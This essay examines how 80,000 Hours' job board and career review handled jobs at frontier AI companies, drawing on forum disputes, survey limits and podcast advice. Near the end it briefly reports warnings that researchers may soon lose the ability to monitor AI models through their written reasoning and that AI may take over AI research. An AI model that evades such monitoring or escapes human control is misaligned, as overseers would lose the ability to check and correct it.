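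Some jobs are hard to classify as safety or commercial work, even when they are described openly. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a separate site that takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and another careers service, has advertised a product manager role for safeguards at Anthropic, at $305,000 to $385,000 a year. The person would lead the design and deployment of protections for Anthropic's models and products, which reduces misuse and also helps Anthropic sell those products.

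### Who needs the board to find OpenAI?

A commenter called Elizabeth asked Barnes to defend the listing separately from the job. Elizabeth questioned whether anyone who would do good safety work at OpenAI, the most publicised AI company in the world, needed 80,000 Hours to tell them about it. The listing was more likely, Elizabeth thought, to influence people who already knew about OpenAI but were hesitating, because they would take it as a sign of approval. Elizabeth added that warnings might even make this worse, because readers would assume a job must be superb if 80,000 Hours listed it anyway.

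Elizabeth's question is the hardest to answer, though people who know about OpenAI may not know that a particular team is hiring this week, and a good candidate with a demanding job might never check. The argument is also weaker for information security, as Elizabeth acknowledged, because a security specialist might not think of working at an AI company. Jeff Kaufman, who defended listing useful jobs at bad organisations, eventually did not object to dropping OpenAI's safety jobs. He was not convinced that the listings changed anyone's plans for the better, but he also saw little harm in them, assuming that people who use the board read it carefully. Barnes did not answer Elizabeth in the discussion of Raemon's post.

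### A rating agency, or two boards

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which is useless if it cannot give bad ratings. Many people had trusted what effective altruists said about Sam Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed, and suffered for it. In his own draft of a warning, Habryka compared working at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm it does, and called most OpenAI jobs outside safety and security substantially harmful.

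The comparison shows a weakness in the board's design. 80,000 Hours treats a job's absence as neutral, so it cannot express disapproval by leaving a company out, and removing OpenAI would not have told readers why. It can give an employer a bad rating only in the employer's description. Habryka's demand for blunter descriptions therefore addressed this weakness more directly than Raemon's demand for removal, although 80,000 Hours could have done both.

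Owen Cotton-Barratt largely accepted the comparison but wanted a more courteous tone. He doubted that any warning could solve the problem, because 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good and does endorse many of the organisations it lists, so people will assume it endorses the rest. He proposed one section for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and another for every job that might be valuable. If 80,000 Hours wanted only the broader list, he said, it should rename the board and move it off its website.

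Habryka liked the idea of separate sections, but he worried about any board that left out good jobs because the association was embarrassing or a funder objected. Separate sections would also force 80,000 Hours to say publicly which employers it did not endorse, and Caleb had already heard that it was reluctant to do that.

Cotton-Barratt also said the current approach would look much better if a survey found that fewer than 10% of people browsing the board thought 80,000 Hours was more or less endorsing the organisations. Kaufman, arguing the other side, said he would favour a split if many users were newcomers who ignored the warnings. Cale's poll does not settle this, because it was about career capital. 80,000 Hours would learn more by asking visitors on the board itself than by rewriting the warning again.

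### The later dispute with Geoffrey Miller

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller had argued in 2024 that effective altruists should stigmatise AI companies instead of recruiting for them. In a later exchange on the forum, he accused 80,000 Hours of listing dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including roles in capabilities development, lobbying and "propaganda". Barnes asked which ones he meant, since the policy was now not to post capabilities roles at frontier AI companies. Miller didn't name any, but argued that nobody could keep a superintelligent AI under control for long, so all safety research at companies trying to build one was safetywashing.

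Miller may be right about that, but an argument that the advice is mistaken doesn't support the accusation that 80,000 Hours was secretly listing capabilities jobs. Barnes's statement also shows how much the job board's policy had changed since Hilton defended non-safety jobs in February 2024.

Another commenter, Jason, objected more narrowly that the word "handpicked" suggests that doing the job well will improve the world. Jason argued that if 80,000 Hours wanted people to take harmful jobs to do less damage than someone else would, it would have to tell them so. Barnes replied that 80,000 Hours would not post such jobs, or jobs that someone would have to do badly in order to do good. It might post a job in which an average recruit would do harm but someone from its own audience would do good, though Barnes could not think of an example. That possible exception relies on the same confidence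 in the board's users that Raemon had questioned.

### More AI jobs and stronger warnings

In July 2026 Barnes narrowed the board further, announcing in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* that 80,000 Hours would no longer post mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. Barnes explained that AI had advanced faster that year than expected, and that experienced people could now do much more good by working on its risks. Jobs in biosecurity, nuclear security and a few other fields were unaffected. Barnes conceded that the decision could be wrong and linked to other job boards for people who disagreed with it.

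Entry-level and junior jobs in the three areas stayed on the board because they could teach skills useful for later work on AI. A charity that advertises a junior global health job wants someone to work on global health, but 80,000 Hours partly hopes that person will eventually leave for AI. It promised to make this clearer on the board, but until it does, visitors could misunderstand these listings in the way Cale described in 2022.

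Barnes expected to lose few users. Since 80,000 Hours turned its focus to AGI in March 2025, about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI, 4% on an even mix, and 8% only or mostly on other jobs. The figures suggest that the change would inconvenience a minority, but they are weak evidence of what people originally wanted, because 80,000 Hours had been promoting AI jobs throughout that period and people looking for other work had reason to go elsewhere. The AI category also includes jobs in government and nonprofits, so the 88% does not measure interest in AI companies.

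The warnings have become much harsher since 2024. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* page listed 30 jobs in safety, policy and security, above a statement that the organisation had concerns about OpenAI's record and did "not recommend almost any roles" there. 80,000 Hours kept the listings because OpenAI might create AGI within a decade, which could make safety and security work there extremely important, and it invited anyone with an offer to get in touch for advice.

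In late November 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* page listed 38 jobs, also limited to safety, policy and security. On that page, 80,000 Hours warned that the frontier AI companies were racing to build AI that improves itself, and called this "gambling with our future". It advised readers to take a safety role at one of these companies only if they had a "confident case" for the role's effect on safety and had run that case by other people. This is far stronger than anything the board published about OpenAI in the summer of 2024, and it asks applicants for roughly the plan that Raemon thought they would need. But the Anthropic page criticised the frontier companies as a group and nothing that Anthropic in particular had done, whereas the OpenAI page criticised OpenAI's own record.

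## What the published advice says about AI companies, and how it changed

The warnings on the job board link to 80,000 Hours' career review of frontier AI companies, which dates from June 2023. 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite the review in May 2024, the month OpenAI's Superalignment team collapsed, because the events of the previous year had made it more worried about these companies. It published the new version that August. Raemon complained about the job board in July, after 80,000 Hours had decided on the rewrite, so the complaint cannot have prompted it.

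### The 2023 and 2024 versions

In both versions, 80,000 Hours concludes "it's complicated" and says that a job at one of these companies is the best option for some readers, but much of the rest changed. The table compares the older version, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, with the newer one.

| Subject | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First advantage | "Many roles" could do a lot to reduce risks | "Some roles" could |
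| Third advantage | A chance to shape the company's approach to governance and security | High pay and prestige |
| First drawback | It can be extremely hard to get in | The work could contribute to AI that causes extreme harm, or speed it up |
| Second drawback | The work could contribute to harmful AI | Money and social pressure can make it harder to think objectively |
| Capabilities roles | Many, especially junior ones, "will not be harmful" | Avoid them unless you trust the company to be a force for good |
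| The companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "seem reasonably inclined towards safety" | All three have expressed concern about catastrophe, but OpenAI's record raises doubts |

The first drawback listed in 2023 could apply to any competitive profession. In the second version, the harm comes first, and the hope of reforming a company from inside "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join.

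The advice on jobs outside safety changed most. In 2023 80,000 Hours thought advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful overall, but guessed that recommending such work was still sometimes right. It told readers to avoid certain jobs, such as marketing or making the training of very large models more efficient, unless they felt "awesome" about the company being a force for good. In 2024 it extended this advice to nearly every job that doesn't target catastrophic risks, including design, HR and operations.

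80,000 Hours also became more willing to judge particular companies. When a commenter on the forum copy of the 2023 review asked which company an engineer should choose, 80,000 Hours replied that it had no confident view. The 2024 version describes the fight over Sam Altman and the computing power that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received, and a footnote questions Altman's sincerity. The review also criticizes Meta for not acknowledging catastrophic risks. It makes no specific criticism of Anthropic, which it describes as the company whose safety policy others copied and the top scorer on AI Lab Watch.

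That contrast was easier to defend in August 2024 than it is now. In September 2026 the review still described the industry "as of summer 2024" and said AGI might arrive "in the next few decades", although 80,000 Hours' strategy page says within the next decade. The review does warn that it may go out of date quickly.

Its editors had made small changes in the meantime. They added a mention of OpenAI's legal fight to loosen its nonprofit's control, and a link to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, in which Joe Carlsmith explains his decision to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Carlsmith had shown the post to communications staff at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic before publishing it, though he wrote that he spoke only for himself. Adding more bad news about OpenAI and a sympathetic account of joining Anthropic is the clearest sign of uneven treatment in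 the review, but it is a weak one, because the review already had a list of concerns about OpenAI for editors to extend.

### Which jobs it tells readers to refuse

The review depends on the idea that some jobs do good even at a company that does harm. Barnes defended the security listings at OpenAI in the same way. But 80,000 Hours thinks communications work is useful only if the company deserves to succeed. People who want to boycott these companies mostly doubt that the good and the harm can be separated this neatly.

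The review's argument against most other jobs is that they speed up AI. 80,000 Hours calls this argument "very powerful" but gives several reasons why it may not always be decisive.

One of the review's claims is that training larger models speeds up AI development most, while fine-tuning a finished model or building applications on it does so less. This claim is weaker now. In September 2024, a month after the rewrite, OpenAI released o1, a model that owed much of its improvement to reinforcement learning after the initial training. Someone relying on the review today could take a job in post-training believing it to be one of the less harmful options.

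Another argument is the "hardware overhang". If AI research slows down while the supply of chips keeps growing, researchers might later have so much computing power that progress comes in a sudden jump, with less time to study each generation of models. Critics reply that successful AI products are a major reason chipmakers expand, so faster progress also leads to more chips. The review includes a partial concession to these critics in a footnote: OpenAI's version of the argument looks weaker when Altman is pursuing large computing ventures of his own.

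80,000 Hours also thinks it might be good for an unusually responsible company to move faster if that keeps reckless companies out of the lead, but adds that this only works if such a company exists. Given how the review describes the companies, readers who think one exists will probably pick Anthropic, and they could use the argument to justify almost any job there.

### Would someone else do it anyway?

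The 2024 version added a section on replaceability. 80,000 Hours argues that a person who gets an offer would probably do the work better than the runner-up. It also thinks that high salaries and fast hiring show a shortage of talent. If so, a new recruit adds to the company's workforce instead of just taking a job someone else would have filled. Even if the harm would happen regardless, 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case for not being the one who does it.

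Defenders of safety jobs often reply that if people who worry about AI refuse these jobs, the companies will fill them with people who worry less. This is consistent with 80,000 Hours' view, since a recruit who is better than the runner-up does more harm in a harmful job and more good in a useful one. But "better" here means better by the employer's standards. A company that hires for speed and loyalty may have picked someone who writes excellent code and never objects to anything, so its offer is little evidence that the applicant would make it safer. The Superalignment team also had people who cared a great deal, but they still did not get the computing power.

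80,000 Hours still includes an argument similar to replaceability in another footnote, which quotes an anonymous expert. The expert noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000 to work on capabilities. After learning the skills, the expert argued, the same person could contribute far more to the much smaller field of AI safety.

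The 1/6,000 figure is misleading for this decision. Most of those authors were not building the largest models, and the review says that building larger models does the most to speed up dangerous AI. An engineer who joins a team training such models adds much more than 1/6,000 to that work. 80,000 Hours is "wary of this kind of argument" because people can use it to excuse unethical acts, but it declines to say that the argument is always wrong.

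### What the experts were asked

The quotation comes from the first of three surveys behind the review. 80,000 Hours approached the 22 people it thought would know most about roles that advance AI capabilities, and deliberately included people who disagreed. It asked whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to such roles or avoid them. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers without names in *Anonymous advice*.

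They disagreed widely. One saw "lots of considerations in both directions of comparable magnitudes". Another started from the premise that nobody had a plan for stopping AGI from destroying the world. A third wished AI companies would slow down a little, but had reservations.

The survey shows that informed people disagreed, but not which view was more common, because 80,000 Hours chose the 22 people for their variety and half of them did not answer. Anonymity probably made the replies franker, but it also means readers cannot tell which came from employees of an AI company or Coefficient Giving. This matters because someone who has taken a capabilities role has a personal reason to defend taking one.

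The survey was also limited to work that advances capabilities, which 80,000 Hours now mostly advises against. It didn't test the review's main positive claim, that some safety roles are among the best jobs in the world for reducing AI risk, or cover which companies deserve trust.

The two follow-up surveys may have done so, but the review gives no numbers, questions or results for either, and says only that they took place over two years. 80,000 Hours described its own research as "medium-depth" in 2023 and "in-depth" in 2024, and the only new evidence it listed was the third survey. If it published the anonymous answers to the later surveys, as it did with the first, readers could judge whether the experts or the editors became more worried.

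### Advice to stay out altogether

Some critics reject safety roles too. The forum post *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argued against them. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the first version of the career review, replied under the post for 80,000 Hours in early 2024. He disagreed outright and also defended listing jobs outside safety.

Opponents of joining AI companies often argue that no newcomer will be able to slow a company down. That is probably true of almost any individual, but it is a better argument against joining to change the company's direction than against joining to secure its models or study how they fail. 80,000 Hours recommends jobs securing models or studying their failures, and tells readers not to count on changing a company's direction.

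The worry about trust is harder to answer. An academic who had written a report on trustworthy AI with OpenAI researchers said on the forum that the experience had increased their trust in the company. Those researchers had supported protections for whistleblowers, and some had proposed them. Meanwhile, without the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI's leaders were writing the clauses that threatened departing employees' equity. The researchers' honesty made the company look better than it was. The review warns about conflicts of interest when a company's policy staff help write the rules for their own industry, but it says little about how conscientious employees can mislead outsiders just by working at the company.

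It does suggest that employees can become part of a company's "conscience", as a bonus to their main work. Two readers who had stood up to previous employers thought this made it sound too easy. One had helped get a bullying manager fired from a media company, called it the hardest thing they had ever done, and resigned as soon as the investigation ended. The other had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute, then faced intimidating HR meetings over trivial comments and became afraid to speak up. That reader concluded that only someone who joins with this as a main goal, and has an unusually strong will, is likely to succeed.

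The review advises readers to prepare to leave by saving money, staying close to people who share their worries, and noticing if their job changes into something harmful. 80,000 Hours' Benjamin Todd made a similar point in *Your Biggest Lever*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, where he discussed the need to keep questioning one's own motives and the influence of peers. This is good advice, but the people whose views have shifted most are the least likely to notice that they need it.

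The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a well-known critic, told 80,000 Hours' podcast host, Rob Wiblin, that the organisation's guidelines were very wrong. His view was close to the position 80,000 Hours later adopted. He thought it was acceptable to take a real safety job at a company after checking that its safety work was legitimate, but not to build dangerous systems at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to gain career capital or influence. 80,000 Hours published the interview and recommends it at the end of its current review. It would have had little reason to do either if it wanted to protect AI companies from criticism.

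### Podcasts and videos

80,000 Hours' podcasts and videos are more up to date than the review, and they show more of what its staff think about Anthropic.

In April 2026 Wiblin defended Anthropic's supporters in "Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?" Its opening, which also appears in 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in AI policy?*, addresses the charge that it is hypocritical to call for more government oversight of AI for years and then oppose the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The piece shows that Wiblin was willing to side with Anthropic in public, but someone could think the Pentagon treated the company unfairly and still think nobody should work there.

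80,000 Hours also made a documentary-style video about OpenAI in 2026. The sources on its companion page, *What should you do next?*, include OpenAI's announcements and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, whose subtitle describes the company's race for dominance as reckless. On the page, 80,000 Hours tells staff at frontier AI companies that their influence "may disappear soon". Its examples from OpenAI include current employees whose objections to the company's political activities led it to make commitments, and two people who left, one for the UK government's AI Security Institute. The page does not mention Open Philanthropy's earlier grant to OpenAI or its seat on OpenAI's board.

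By the autumn, 80,000 Hours was giving a lot of space to people who wanted the whole industry to slow down. Its *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises lectures by Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, who thinks AI developers should probably slow down now. In another episode, Wiblin attacked all three leading companies. He accused Anthropic of pushing a federal bill that would make it harder to stop dangerous training, OpenAI of firing three safety researchers on evidence "somewhere between weak and nonexistent", and Google DeepMind of having staff sign lifelong promises not to criticise Google. He also said that being "a pain in the ass" to these companies was a legitimate and underrated career.

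That episode is strong evidence that 80,000 Hours can criticise Anthropic, since Wiblin could easily have left the company out. It does not show whether he would judge the same conduct equally harshly at each of the three companies, because they had done different things.

80,000 Hours is less consistent about disclosing ties. Wiblin introduced an interview with Karnofsky by calling him "Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky", but the career review's list of recommended episodes gives only his name. In its summary for another guest, Luke Muehlhauser, 80,000 Hours describes him as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving and mentions one of the funder's new projects, but doesn't say that Coefficient Giving is its largest donor. The summaries of episodes that criticise Anthropic also leave out the funder's ties to the company, so the omission isn't limited to friendly coverage.

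Wiblin's October 2026 episode, "It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess their work", is the most direct recent advice to people already working at AI companies. He asks them to reconsider whether their current job is their best opportunity to do good, and to move if it is not. His reason is that many technical staff, including Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, think companies could hand AI research over entirely to AI systems as early as 2027. He argues that anyone who believes this should make sure their work either delays the handover or makes it less likely to end in disaster.

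He lists eight changes in the situation. Helping to advance capabilities looks worse than before, there is "ever less need" for purely commercial work, and there are new opportunities outside the companies. He also warns that researchers may soon lose the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning, that safety tests risk misleading the public, and that fixing surface symptoms is unproductive if the deeper problems remain. Finally, he says that staff have less and less time left to organise, and that working to slow the whole industry down is now a major opportunity.

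Wiblin assumes that most of the people he is addressing are already trying to improve things, and he does not tell them all to resign. But his timetable weakens one of the career review's main arguments for joining an AI company. The review says that career capital can matter more than direct impact for people starting out, partly because they have many years left to use it. If Clark is right, a graduate who joins Anthropic in 2027 to prepare for later safety work may have almost no time to do that work before AI systems take over the research.
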